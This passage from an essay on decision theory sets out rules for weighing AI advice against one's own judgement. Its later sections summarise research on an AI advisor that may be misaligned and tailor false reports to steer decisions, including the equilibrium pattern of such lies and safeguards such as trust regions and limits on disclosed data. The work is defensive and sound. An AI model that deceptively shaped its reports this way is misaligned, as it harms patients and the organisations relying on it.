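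For patients with neither symptom, the answers conflict, because having no cough counts against the lower step and having no fever counts in favour of the upper one. Taking the upper step alone would be worth +20 and −30, which is worse than the intermediate treatment for both diseases, so these patients also get the intermediate treatment. With two states and n actions there are n − 1 steps, so the agency never needs more than n − 1 sources.

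With three or more states, a decision-maker may need several sources even to choose between two actions. Suppose states A, B and C are equally likely, and acting earns 1 in A or C but loses 0.9 in B. One source reveals whether the state is C, and another reveals whether it is A. With either source alone, she should always act, which earns a total of 1.1 across the three states. With both, she can recognise B and refrain from acting there, which raises the total to 2. The general solution again splits the payoffs into components and assigns each to the source that is best for it, but the best split is harder to find.

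Each source in this example would recommend acting every time, so if the sources sent only their recommendations, she would be back to 1.1. De Oliveira and colleagues show that recommendations are enough when there are two states, and that probabilities for each state are enough in general. With more than two states, it is therefore safer to ask an AI for its probabilities than for its preferred action.

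### Overall accuracy and selective deference

The two-confidence example has two states and two actions, so the best-source theorem applies. The decision-maker is right in 90% of her confident cases and 55% of her unsure ones, or 72.5% overall. Suppose she knows that the AI is right 75% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, but no longer assumes that it is equally accurate in her confident and unsure cases.

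| Rule | AI right in 50% of confident and 100% of unsure cases | AI right in 75% of both | AI right in 100% of confident and 50% of unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her own answer | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Defer when unsure | 95% | 82.5% | 70% |
| Always follow the AI | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Of the three rules, only deferring when unsure can leave her below her baseline. This can happen if the AI does well mainly on questions she already finds easy, because she then follows it only where it is weak. Always following the AI guarantees 75%, and by the theorem no rule guarantees more.

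To see why, suppose that over 1,000 cases the AI gives the same answer as she does except in 25 unsure cases, where it corrects her mistake. The AI is then right 750 times, and nobody who sees both answers can do better.

More generally, if the AI's overall accuracy q is above one half, deferring when unsure guarantees an accuracy of only q − 0.05. In the worst case, the AI is right whenever she is confident, and she overrules it in the 5% of all cases where she is confident but wrong. Selective deference therefore guarantees a gain over her baseline only if q exceeds 77.5%. Even then, following the AI everywhere guarantees 5 points more, but she gives up the chance of reaching 95% accuracy through selective deference.

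The theorem also covers sources whose accuracy is known only within a range. Under maxmin, she should then use the source with the higher minimum accuracy. With the log that put the AI's accuracy between 60% and 85%, she should keep her own answers, since 60% is below her 72.5%, unless she can also assume a minimum accuracy in her unsure cases.

The result is different if she knows the AI's accuracy separately for the cases where she is confident and the cases where she is unsure, because she can then use the better source in each group. If the AI is right 75% of the time in both, deferring to it when she is unsure guarantees the 82.5% accuracy shown in the table, however much her errors overlap with the AI's. She needs to know the AI's accuracy only in the cases where she would use its advice, and she can measure it on a sample of those cases.

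### Judging the overlap after the forecasts arrive

De Oliveira and colleagues assume that the decision maker chooses her rule before seeing the signals, which they consider natural for a guideline that covers many people. They suggest that the approach in Levy and Razin's *Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures* (2020) may be better for someone who faces a single case and already has the signals.

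She will make this later judgement badly if she treats every correlation as possible. Suppose she is unsure but leans towards yes, and the AI, which is right 75% of the time, also answers yes. The probability of yes could then be anything from 10% to 100%, with the low figure applying if the AI mostly agrees with her when both are wrong. If she applied maxmin here, she would toss a coin even though the two sources agree.

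Levy and Razin avoid this by limiting how strong the correlation can be. They assume that the probability of any combination of state and signals lies between 1/a and a times what it would be if the sources were independent given the state, where a is at least 1 and a = 1 means independence. They prove that, with two states, she should calculate the odds as if the sources were independent and then allow the odds to be up to a² times higher or lower.

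For example, suppose yes and no are initially equally likely, and two forecasters each give yes a 70% probability. If they are independent, the odds are (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4, or a probability of 84%. With a = 2, the probability can be anywhere from 58% to 96%. A bet that costs 0.65 and pays 1 on yes is worth taking after one forecast of 70%, but someone who applies maxmin refuses it after a second forecast of 70%. Levy and Razin connect this loss of confidence with dilation. De Oliveira and colleagues show that when there are two states and the decision maker chooses her rule in advance, she can always attain the highest worst-case payoff with a rule that follows her sources whenever they all recommend the same action.

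As the number of forecasts grows, the opposite problem appears. Ten forecasts of 70% give combined odds of about 4,800 to 1 if they are independent, and with a = 2 the probability is still at least 99.9%. Someone who allows for some correlation, but not for more as sources are added, acts almost as if the sources were independent. Ten AI models with similar training could easily produce this false certainty.

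### When she sees only the forecasts

The decision-maker knows even less in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017). She sees the experts' probabilities but doesn't know how often the event happens or how the experts reached their figures. Her loss is the squared error of the probability she announces. Regret is her expected loss minus that of someone who knows the joint distribution and sees all the experts' information.

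With no restriction on the joint distribution, she can't guarantee a regret below 0.25. Suppose an event happens exactly when two fair coins land differently, and each expert sees one coin. Both experts always forecast 50%, so the best she can do is say 50% and lose 0.25, while someone who saw both coins would lose nothing. Always saying 50% also limits her regret to 0.25 in every other case, so it gives the best possible guarantee.

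This example is harmless under maxmin, because information she can't extract doesn't make her worse off. Under regret, that information counts as a missed opportunity. The two criteria also differ when she follows an AI that is right 75% of the time. She has the best guarantee, but she misses 20 points if the AI happens to be right in all her unsure cases.

Modest assumptions about two experts reduce the regret a great deal:

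| What she knows about the experts | Rule | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always say 50% | 0.25 |
| One has all the other's information and more, but she doesn't know which | Average the forecasts | 0.0625 |
| The same | Follow the more extreme forecast | At least 0.0714 |
| The same | Best possible rule | 0.0225 |
| Their signals are independent given the state | Use the average forecast as the base rate, then combine | 0.0260 |

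Arieli and colleagues prove that no rule can get regret below 0.0225 for independent signals. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) computes a rule that almost reaches this limit, and *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) cites a regret of 0.0226 for the same problem.

More experts don't necessarily help. With many experts whose signals are independent and equally informative, the lowest regret she can guarantee rises back towards 0.25, because she doesn't know the base rate. If she knew it, she could combine the forecasts perfectly. Most people who use AI advice have at least a rough idea of the base rate and of their own accuracy, so these results probably overstate the difficulty they face.

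Another useful assumption is that the sources are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the others. This excludes the two coins. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that following one of k experts at random then achieves at least 1/k of the improvement possible with all their information. With two experts that is half, and no rule guarantees a larger share without further assumptions. Following a random expert can still leave her below her baseline, since she may be the better of the two. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) studies the gains from asking experts for more than their forecasts, but its results depend heavily on the signals being independent.

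### What partial knowledge restores

One objection to the best-source theorem is that people usually know something about how their sources are correlated. In the treatment example, a clinic could test some patients who have neither a cough nor a fever. If more than 40% of such patients have Covid, treating them along with everyone who has a cough earns more than 8.5. In the two-confidence example, some rule can beat 75% if the AI agrees with her in fewer than 80% of her confident cases.

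She can check that without knowing any of the right answers. If she and the AI agree in 74% of her confident cases, for instance, the AI is right in at most 84% of them. Because its overall accuracy is 75%, it must then be right in at least 66% of her unsure cases. Deferring when unsure now guarantees an accuracy of 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 78%, which beats both her baseline and always following the AI. If they agreed in 90% of her confident cases, the AI might be right in all of them, and the guarantee would fall back to 70%.

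Levy and Razin's limit on correlation has a similar effect if she chooses her rule in advance. With a = 1.5, the AI must be wrong in at least 25% / 1.5 = 16.7% of her confident cases, so it is right in at least 66.7% of her unsure ones. Deferring to the AI when she is unsure then guarantees 78.3% accuracy.

It doesn't help a person to know that her errors and the AI's are related only because she and the AI learned from the same material. De Oliveira and colleagues show that this doesn't rule out any joint distribution, since a suitable common source could produce each one. Knowing how the errors of two AI models relate to each other is more useful, because she can treat the pair as a single source and apply the theorem as before. The theorem doesn't directly cover a person who knows how her errors relate to the first model's, and how the first model's relate to the second's, but not how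 hers relate to the second's.

A decision-maker who knows which types of case each source can tell apart can restore a gain without direct evidence on correlation. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, give an example with three equally common types of case. One expert forecasts 30% for types 1 and 2 and 70% for type 3. Another forecasts 10% for type 1 and 60% for types 2 and 3. Both are calibrated, so the probabilities for types 1 and 2 average 30%. Since the probability for type 1 is 10%, the probability for type 2 must be 50%. The combined forecasts of 10%, 50% and 70% are at least as useful as either expert's in any decision. A decision-maker who doesn't know the types can still use calibration to narrow her uncertainty set, and *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) shows how to compute the maxmin rule for that set efficiently.

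It is dangerous to assume moderate correlation without evidence. Levy and Razin describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts rated securities backed by large pools of loans using models that allowed only modest correlation between defaults. The rating agency Moody's acknowledged to the official US inquiry that it had too little data on defaults to measure the correlation. After the crisis, its analysts took the worst case from their simulations and multiplied it by a factor to make it even worse.

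## Advice from an AI that may be misaligned

The rules so far treat the AI's answer as a signal of unknown quality. The answer may be wrong or repeat the decision-maker's own mistakes, but it doesn't depend on what she plans to do with it. A misaligned AI, which pursues some goal other than hers, could instead report whatever leads her to the action that serves that goal. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out how she should use an AI that may be misaligned when she can assign a probability to its being truthful.

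### The model

The decision maker knows the prior probability of each of N possible states and has a signal that the advisor doesn't see. The advisor uses separate information to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. With probability α, called the alignment probability, it reports this belief truthfully. Otherwise it may send any report and can tailor it to her decision rule.

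She knows α, and she knows how informative a truthful report would be. Given the state, her signal and the advisor's information are independent. Her uncertainty set therefore contains one joint distribution for each way in which a misaligned advisor might choose its reports. She picks the rule with the highest value of

α × (expected payoff if the advisor is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff that false reports could cause).

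This is maxmin with a known chance of a good advisor. Here α is the weight on the good case, not on the bad case as in alpha-maxmin. The decision maker's baseline earns the same amount however the advisor behaves, so a higher worst-case payoff again guarantees a gain over it.

### Trust regions

A misaligned advisor can bring about any response that the decision maker's rule ever gives by sending the report that triggers it. The harm it can do therefore depends only on the list of possible responses, not on which report triggers each one. Once the decision maker has fixed the list, she should match responses to reports in the way that works best with a truthful advisor.

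Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one built on a trust region, a set of beliefs that the decision maker is willing to act on. If the AI's reported belief lies inside the region, she takes it at face value and combines it with her own signal. If it lies outside, she replaces it with the closest belief in the region and acts on that.

The trusted belief m′ closest to a report m is the one she would lose the least payoff by acting on if m were correct. This loss is called the Bregman distance from m to m′. It depends on her decision problem, since a change in belief that never affects her actions loses her no payoff. Unlike ordinary distance, the distance from m to m′ can differ from the distance from m′ to m. If her loss is the squared error of a probability forecast, the distance is the squared difference between the two probabilities.

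Enlarging the region lets her make more use of a truthful advisor, but it also lets a misaligned advisor exploit more extreme responses. The region contains every belief if the advisor is certain to be truthful, and only her starting probabilities if it is certain to be misaligned, in which case she ignores the advice. With two states, the region is an interval that widens steadily as α rises above 1/2. With more states, the region can always be a single connected piece, but its shape may be complicated, and Dworczak and Smolin do not expect a manageable description that covers every case.

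### A doctor with an AI that reads scans

In their medical example, a doctor must decide whether a patient needs further tests. She has interviewed the patient, and an AI has analysed a preliminary result such as an x-ray. Half of all patients are ill. In the simplest version, she scores 1 for testing an ill patient or not testing a healthy one, and 0 otherwise.

The doctor's probability of illness is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 across patients, and so is the AI's. If she trusts the AI completely, she should order the test when the two probabilities add up to at least 1. Without the AI, she orders it when her own probability is at least 0.5 and is right for 75% of patients.

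For α above 1/2, the lower end of the trust region is

[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α,

and the upper end is 1 minus this. At α = 0.75, the region runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. Suppose the AI reports a 0.95 probability of illness and the doctor's own probability is 0.3. At face value, the two add up to 1.25, and combining them by Bayes' rule gives an 89% chance of illness, so she would order the test. Under the optimal rule, she replaces 0.95 with 0.64. The sum is now 0.94 and the combined probability is 43%, so she doesn't order it.

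Whatever the AI reports, a doctor who follows this rule will not order a test if her own probability is below 0.36 and will order one if it is above 0.64. The figures below use the formula and the example's assumptions. Accuracy means the lowest expected accuracy that false reports could cause.

| Alignment probability | Trust region | Patients for whom the report can matter | Accuracy with the trust region | Accuracy at face value |
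|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 only | 0% | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 28% | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 52% | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 84% | 82.8% | 82.8% |

At α = 0.75, taking the AI's advice at face value could lower her accuracy well below her 75% baseline. The trust region guarantees a gain, though only of 1.7 percentage points. At α = 0.99, the two rules guarantee almost the same accuracy.

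These figures average over the chance that the AI is misaligned. At α = 0.75, the trust region gives her an accuracy of 80.2% if the AI is truthful and 66.1% if it is misaligned and does as much harm as it can. Taking every report at face value would give 83.3% and 25%. The trust region is about 3 points less accurate with a truthful AI and 41 points more accurate with the worst misaligned one, but her accuracy can still fall below her baseline if the AI is misaligned. This matters for a hospital that uses one system to read every scan. If that system is misaligned throughout, the hospital's accuracy will be 66%, not the average of 76.7%.

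Finding an illness may also matter more to her than avoiding a needless test. Dworczak and Smolin show that the trust region then moves up, so she trusts high reports more and low ones less. This is because her best plan becomes less sensitive to new information when illness is already likely, so a false report can do less harm there. But the shift is slight. If testing an ill patient is worth ten times as much as sparing a healthy one, their equations give a region at α = 0.9 of about 0.25 to 0.77 instead of 0.24 to 0.76. Her readiness to order the test changes much more, since she now orders it whenever the combined probability is at least 9%.

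Dworczak and Smolin see a similar caution in how hospitals already use imaging AI, mostly as a second reader or to decide which scans a doctor should look at first. They suggest that organisations define an approved range for a system's outputs and either replace outputs outside it with the nearest approved value or send them for extra checks. Replacing extreme reports limits the damage a misaligned system can do, but doesn't identify the system as misaligned. In the example, such a system can do just as much damage by reporting 0.64 as by reporting 0.95.

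### Why she does not have to bind herself

In the earlier betting example, a maxmin rule chosen in advance could look wrong once the message arrived. One might expect the same problem here, since a doctor who hears a report of 0.95 may doubt her plan to treat it as 0.64.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that she has no reason to abandon the plan, at least when there are finitely many possible reports and private signals. They treat the problem as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In one equilibrium, the misaligned advisor does as much harm as possible given her rule, and her rule is the best response to that advisor. If she assumes a misaligned advisor would behave this way and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, she arrives at the trust region after every report. They also verify that the result holds with two states and a continuous range of reports.

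For example, at α = 0.75, a misaligned AI in equilibrium sends high reports for patients who are probably healthy, whose average probability of illness is 0.25. It spreads these false reports over the whole range above 0.64, sending the more extreme ones more often. About 13% of reports of 0.70 are then false, compared with about 44% of reports of 0.95. The average probability of illness among patients with a report of 0.95 is therefore 0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.25, or about 0.64. Anyone who expects this pattern of false reports will choose to treat 0.95 as 0.64, even without having committed to do so beforehand.

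She still can't look for the worst possible advisor anew after each report. Suppose there are 100 possible reports and a truthful AI sends each equally often. It sends any particular report in 0.75% of all cases, while a misaligned AI that always sent that report would send it in 25%. If she imagined such an AI after whatever report she received, she would conclude that 97% of these reports were false, and she would trust none of them. As in the betting example, she would be imagining a different AI after each report. She avoids this by updating against one fixed pattern of lies.

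In principle, the doctor doesn't need a written rule if she can work out the equilibrium, but few doctors could do that between patients. Dworczak and Smolin recommend that organisations specify concrete protocols in advance rather than rely on informal judgements about when to trust the AI.

### How likely truthfulness must be

An advisor that is too likely to be misaligned is worth nothing in the worst case, because its false reports can cancel the truthful ones. Dworczak and Smolin define the minimal viable alignment as the highest probability of alignment at which this can happen. They prove that it lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of states, so with two states it is exactly 1/2.

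A yes-or-no question to which the AI knows the right answer illustrates the two-state threshold. If the AI tells the truth half the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise, it says yes half the time whichever answer is right, so its report carries no information.

The general argument for the upper limit of 1/2 is similar. To cancel the truthful reports, the false ones must vary with the state in the opposite direction. They must also vary α/(1 − α) times as strongly, because there are α truthful reports for every 1 − α false ones. But a misaligned advisor has only the same information as an aligned one, and however it scrambles its reports, they can't vary more strongly with the state than that information does. If α is above 1/2, the required ratio is above 1, so the false reports can't cancel the truthful ones.

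With more states, a much lower alignment probability can be enough. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have any of three illnesses, and the AI knows which. If it is truthful a third of the time and otherwise names each of the two wrong illnesses equally often, it names each illness a third of the time whatever the patient has, and the doctor learns nothing. If α is 0.4 instead, the AI names the true illness at least 40% of the time. Its reports would be uninformative only if it named each illness as often for patients without that illness as for patients with it. It would then have to name each of the three at least 40% of the time, which is impossible because the total would exceed 100%. So the reports must carry some information. A doctor with no other evidence who accepts the AI's diagnosis is right at least 40% of the time, compared with a third if she guesses.

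Adding states lowers the threshold only if the advisor's information is also rich enough. If the AI can hold only two beliefs, the threshold is 1/2 however many states there are. Dworczak and Smolin also describe a symmetric case where the advisor's beliefs are spread evenly in every direction around a central point, and the threshold is again 1/2 for any number of states.

Advice that passes the threshold strictly helps in some decision problem. For it to help in a particular problem, the decision maker must be able to use even slightly informative advice. Dworczak and Smolin require her best attainable payoff to be a strictly convex function of her belief, so that any information that might change her belief is valuable to her. The doctor meets this condition because her own estimate of a patient's probability of illness can take any value. Any change in the AI's report, however small,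 will therefore change her decision about some patients near the borderline.

The decision-maker with only two levels of confidence doesn't meet the condition. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time when it is truthful, and a misaligned version reverses its answers, so it is right 20% of the time. If the AI is truthful with probability α and errors are independent, its accuracy is 0.8α + 0.2(1 − α), or 0.2 + 0.6α. She is right 55% of the time when she is unsure, so she gains by deferring only if α is above about 58%. At α = 0.55, the AI is right 53% of the time in the worst case, so she never has a good enough reason to change her answer, even though the AI's answers are informative.

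### Two actions and no information of her own

The trust region widens gradually for the doctor because she has her own information to combine with the AI's. Dworczak and Smolin show that someone with no private information who must choose between two actions should either follow every recommendation or ignore them all, unless following and ignoring are equally good.

Call the actions "act" and "don't act", and give not acting a payoff of 0. For each belief that a truthful AI might report, work out the expected payoff from acting. Then let G be the average gain from acting, counting a belief as 0 if acting would lose, and let L be the average size of the loss, counting a belief as 0 if acting would gain. She should follow the AI if

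α > max(L, G) / (L + G).

The formula comes from comparing three payoffs. She earns G by following a truthful AI, since she acts only when that is worthwhile, and loses L by following one that always recommends the wrong action, since she then acts only when that is harmful. Following the AI therefore guarantees αG − (1 − α)L. Without the AI, she can earn 0 by never acting or G − L by always acting. Following the AI has to beat both, so α must be above L / (L + G) to beat never acting and above G / (L + G) to beat always acting.

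The health agency from the best-source example illustrates the rule. The agency gains 30 from treating a Covid patient and loses 20 from treating a flu patient. Suppose the AI can tell the two apart perfectly.

| Patients and the AI's information | G | L | Alignment probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have Covid, AI knows the disease | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Half have Covid, AI knows only whether the patient has a cough | 8.5 | 3.5 | 71% |
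| A tenth have Covid, AI knows the disease | 3 | 18 | 86% |

G and L always differ by the payoff from treating everyone, which doesn't depend on how much the AI knows. Better information therefore raises both by the same amount and moves the threshold closer to 1/2. The threshold is highest when one action is nearly always right, because a misaligned AI then has many chances to do harm and a truthful one has few chances to help.

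In a decision between two options, α must be at least 1/2 for the advice to be useful, however many states there are. The AI that could name three illnesses was useful at α = 0.4 to a doctor who had to pick one of them. At the same α, it would be useless to a doctor who only had to decide whether to treat for the first illness and had no other information.

### Limiting what the AI can see

The decision-maker can also limit the AI's influence by withholding data from it, rather than filtering its reports. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who chooses which patient attributes to show an AI before it recommends which patients to treat. Her payoff is 1 for each patient she treats successfully, −1 for each she treats unsuccessfully, and 0 for each she leaves untreated.

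In the main example, she knows that the treatment works for 40% of patients. She shows the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, but she doesn't know how the attribute relates to the treatment. The AI reports the success rate in each group, and she treats every group with a reported rate of at least 50%.

At best, the attribute perfectly identifies the 40% of patients who benefit, the AI reports this, and she earns 0.4. At worst, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports a success rate of zero in the 40% group and two thirds in the other 60%. These figures agree with everything she can check, since two thirds of 60% is 40%, the overall success rate she already knows. She treats the whole 60% group, none of whom benefit, and her payoff is −0.6. If she shows the AI nothing, she treats nobody and earns 0.

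She can reduce the risk by choosing an attribute that marks a smaller group. If it marks slightly less than 20% of patients, the AI can't persuade her to treat the unmarked ones, because at least half of them would have to benefit, and that would be more than 40% of all patients. The AI can therefore lead her to treat at most 20% of patients, and the payoffs range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Fudenberg and Liang assume she maximises a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned, so it corresponds to 1 − α in Dworczak and Smolin's model.

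| What she shows the AI | Best case | Worst case | Optimal if the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that marks 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| An attribute that marks just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

When fewer than a third of patients benefit, the AI can never persuade her to treat the larger group, so the size of the marked group limits the harm. If 30% benefit and she will accept at most 10% of patients receiving the treatment in vain, she can show the AI only attributes that mark one group of 10%, or several smaller groups that add up to 10%. The AI then cannot get her to treat any of the other 90%.

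None of these policies guarantees a gain, even if she is nearly sure that the AI is truthful. In the best case, the attribute is as useful as possible, but she doesn't know whether it is. If it is unrelated to the treatment, a truthful AI adds nothing and a misaligned one may still mislead her. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, by contrast, she knows how much a truthful advisor could tell her, and the guarantee depends on this knowledge.

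Fudenberg and Liang get more favourable results when the person choosing which patient attributes to disclose can also limit how informative an attribute might be. If at most a third of patients benefit, she should choose attributes that could prove that a patient needs the treatment but could never prove that one doesn't. In their example, some patterns of irregular heartbeat might be conclusive evidence that a patient needs a heart procedure, but no pattern would rule it out. The ideal disclosure identifies a rare group with very high need and does not distinguish among the rest.

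Suppose 25% of patients benefit and she gives the best and worst cases equal weight. If there is no limit on how informative the attributes might be, showing them to the AI gains her nothing on balance. Under the formula, she chooses attributes for which at least 13% of patients in every group benefit. These attributes could also identify a group, making up 13% of patients, in which everyone benefits. Her payoff is then 0.134 at best and −0.098 at worst, an average of 0.018. The worst case is milder because even the least suitable group contains some patients who benefit. This policy requires her to know that no group has a success rate below 13%, although she doesn't know which groups have high rates.

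In the 2026 revision of *Friend or Foe* by Fudenberg and Liang, the decision-maker also fixes the share of patients to be treated, and the AI only chooses which ones. An organisation can check that share without understanding how the AI chooses. In the example where 40% benefit, setting the share at 40% raises the worst case from −0.6 to −0.4, because the AI can no longer expand treatment to the larger group.

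Combining the two limits can make the AI useful to a decision maker who gives the worst case more than half the weight. In the paper's main example, the treatment works for 4/9 of patients and the worst case has a weight of 5/8. If the attributes could be perfectly informative, treating 4/9 of patients would give a weighted score of −1/9, so she should ignore the AI. If she uses only attributes for which at least a third of patients in every group benefit, and treats a sixth of patients, she scores 1/6 in the best case and −1/18 in the worst. Her weighted score is then 1/36, compared with 0 without the AI.

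The revision also shows where to rely on an AI first. In its example, the success rates are 4/9 for the youngest patients, 7/10 for the middle age group and 1/10 for the oldest. As the decision maker gives more weight to the worst case, she should stop relying on the AI for the oldest patients first, then the middle group, then the youngest. The closer a group's success rate is to one half, the longer she should keep using the AI. The rule based on L and G is consistent with this, since it requires the least trust when the possible gains and losses are about equal.

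### Is a payoff-minimising advisor a sensible model?

In their revision, Fudenberg and Liang defend describing a misaligned AI as one that does as much harm as it can. They reply that the AI's effective goal only has to differ from the decision-maker's, for example because its developers trained it on a measurable substitute for what they wanted. The AI doesn't have to be malicious, conscious or deceptive. This is a good reason to take misalignment seriously, but the description may still be too pessimistic, because a system with a different goal will usually do less harm than one with the opposite goal.

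A stronger defence is that the worst-case advisor sets a limit, whether or not the AI is likely to behave that way. Dworczak and Smolin's rule maximises what the doctor is guaranteed across all possible forms of misalignment, so she doesn't have to know the AI's goal. If the AI is less harmful than the worst case, she does at least as well as the guarantee. Suppose the misaligned version of the AI that reads scans always reports that illness is certain, perhaps because its training rewarded it for the number of tests. At α = 0.75, the trust region then gives the doctor an accuracy of 78.4%, above the guaranteed 76.7%.

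If she knew that misalignment would take this form, however, she could do better by ignoring every report of certain illness and taking all the others at face value. She would then be right 81.3% of the time. At α = 0.3, she could still reach 77.5%, whereas under the worst-case rule she would ignore the AI altogether. In this example, preparing for every form of misalignment instead lowers her accuracy by about 3 percentage points at α = 0.75, about 4 at α = 0.5 and 2.5 at α = 0.3.

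How much the worst-case model exaggerates the danger depends on which action the AI's goal favours. Suppose a misaligned AI always recommends treatment in the health agency's problem. If half the patients have Covid, the agency would treat everyone anyway, so following the AI improves on the baseline at any alignment probability above zero, whereas the threshold in the worst-case model is 60%. If only a tenth have Covid, treatment is seldom right, so always recommending it is almost as harmful as deliberate sabotage. Following the AI is then worthwhile only when the alignment probability is above 83%, close to the worst-case threshold of 86%.

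Herrmann (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, compares expected payoffs and reaches a more permissive conclusion. Trusting an AI with any problem that might arise requires nearly perfect alignment, but delegating decisions in one specific context can be worthwhile despite significant misalignment, because the AI may be more accurate or have better options. This doesn't contradict the worst-case results, because calculating an expected payoff requires some idea of how the AI's goal differs from the decision-maker's, and Dworczak and Smolin's rule doesn't. Fudenberg and Liang's 2025 model allows only for an AI that is fully aligned or fully opposed, and they list partial alignment as a question for future work.

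## Accepting a bounded loss: minimax regret and algorithms with predictions

If the AI's accuracy q could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85, a decision-maker who uses maxmin ignores the AI. She gives up a possible gain of 15 percentage points to avoid a possible loss of 5. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces minimax regret to Savage's objection to this kind of pessimism.

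Minimax regret chooses the decision rule that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from what someone who knew the AI's accuracy could achieve. It therefore penalizes ignoring a good AI as well as following a bad one.

### Deferring in three quarters of unsure cases

In the two-confidence example, she can defer to the AI in none of her unsure cases, in all of them, or in a random share.

| Share of unsure cases in which she defers | Accuracy if q = 0.45 | Accuracy if q = 0.85 | Regret if q = 0.45 | Regret if q = 0.85 |
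|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0 | 15 |
| Half | 70% | 80% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Three quarters | 68.75% | 83.75% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| All | 67.5% | 87.5% | 5 | 0 |

Let p be the share of unsure cases in which she defers. Half of all cases are unsure, and in those she is right 55% of the time. If q is 0.45, she loses 10 percentage points of accuracy in the unsure cases where she defers, so her regret over all cases is 5p points. If q is 0.85, she loses 30 points in the unsure cases where she doesn't defer, so her regret is 15(1 − p) points. The first amount rises with p and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.75, where both are 3.75 points. She keeps her own answers when she is confident, because she is then right 90% of the time and the AI at most 85%.

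This does not guarantee a gain, because she ends up below her baseline whenever q is below 0.55. If q is 0.45, she loses 3.75 points. In return, she can gain up to 11.25 points.

Manski gives a general formula for dividing cases between two options. When one option has a known payoff s and the other's payoff lies between L and U, with s in between, the share for the uncertain option is

(U − s) / (U − L).

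Here that is (0.85 − 0.55) / (0.85 − 0.45) = 0.75. The share is above zero whenever U is above s, so she always makes some use of an AI that might outperform her in her unsure cases. Unlike maxmin, the formula also depends on the upper limit. If q could be as high as 0.90, she would defer in 78% of unsure cases and could lose 3.9 points. If a developer exaggerated a system's best performance, she would therefore take more risk.

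A Bayesian who assigned a probability of 75% to q = 0.45 and 25% to q = 0.85 would be indifferent between all four rows of the table. Someone who uses minimax regret therefore acts as if she seriously doubted the AI but wasn't sure it was worthless.

Manski argues for dividing the cases, so that the decision maker defers to the AI on only some of them, because this balances two kinds of error. If she never defers, she may be ignoring a good AI, and if she always defers, she may be following a bad one. Dividing the cases risks both errors but makes each smaller.

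He uses the same reasoning against the convention in medical research of keeping the established treatment unless a statistical test favours the new one. Researchers usually design such tests with a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 10 to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. They fix these figures without considering how much patients would lose from each error. An organisation that refused to use an AI until someone had proved it better than the staff would be following a similar rule.

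It may still prefer such caution after reflection. Dominitz and Manski find regret appealing because it measures how far a decision can fall short of the best one. But they don't claim that minimax regret is more intelligent than maxmin or expected utility, and they think decision theory leaves that choice open.

### How an unchosen option can change the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose q is either 0.45 or 0.85, and the decision-maker has to use one rule for all her cases. A vendor then offers her a second AI, which does well when the first does badly. She can use either system but not both.

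| Rule | Accuracy if q = 0.45 | Accuracy if q = 0.85 | Largest regret before the offer | Largest regret after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her own answer | 72.5% | 72.5% | 15 | 15 |
| Defer to the first AI when unsure | 67.5% | 87.5% | 5 | 17.5 |
| Always follow the second AI | 85% | 60% | – | 27.5 |

She defers to the first AI until she is offered a second. She then keeps her own answers, although she has learnt nothing new about the first AI and doesn't want the second.

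A defender of regret can reply that the second AI is relevant. For Manski, regret measures how much not knowing the true state worsens a person's decisions. Before the offer, she could lose at most 5 points by not knowing that q was 0.45, because she had nothing better than her own judgement. After it, she could lose 17.5 points, because she could have been right 85% of the time.

This explains why her regret changes, but not why her choice between the first two rules should change. The second AI doesn't affect how many answers she gets right under either rule. If she cares about right answers and not about missed opportunities, the vendor has changed her decision by offering a product she will never buy. An organisation can guard against this by listing the rules it will seriously consider before it compares them, but its choice will still depend on the list.

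Measuring each rule against the baseline avoids the problem. The worst-case improvements are 0 for keeping her own answers, −5 for deferring to the first AI and −12.5 for following the second, regardless of which other rules are available. Maxmin also avoids the problem. But under either criterion she keeps her own answers from the start, so her ranking is stable only because she never uses the AI. Expected utility can give her a stable ranking that does use the AI, but it requires a prior.

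### Decisions about individuals

A planner can use Manski's formula to allocate treatments across a population. When the cases are patients, dividing them between the doctor's judgement and the AI's means assigning each patient at random.

The argument for dividing is much stronger for many decisions than for one. Over 1,000 unsure cases, a doctor who defers in 750 limits the expected loss to 75 right answers, compared with 100 for deferring in all 1,000. With a single patient, the lottery picks only one source, and the patient bears the whole risk that it is the worse one.

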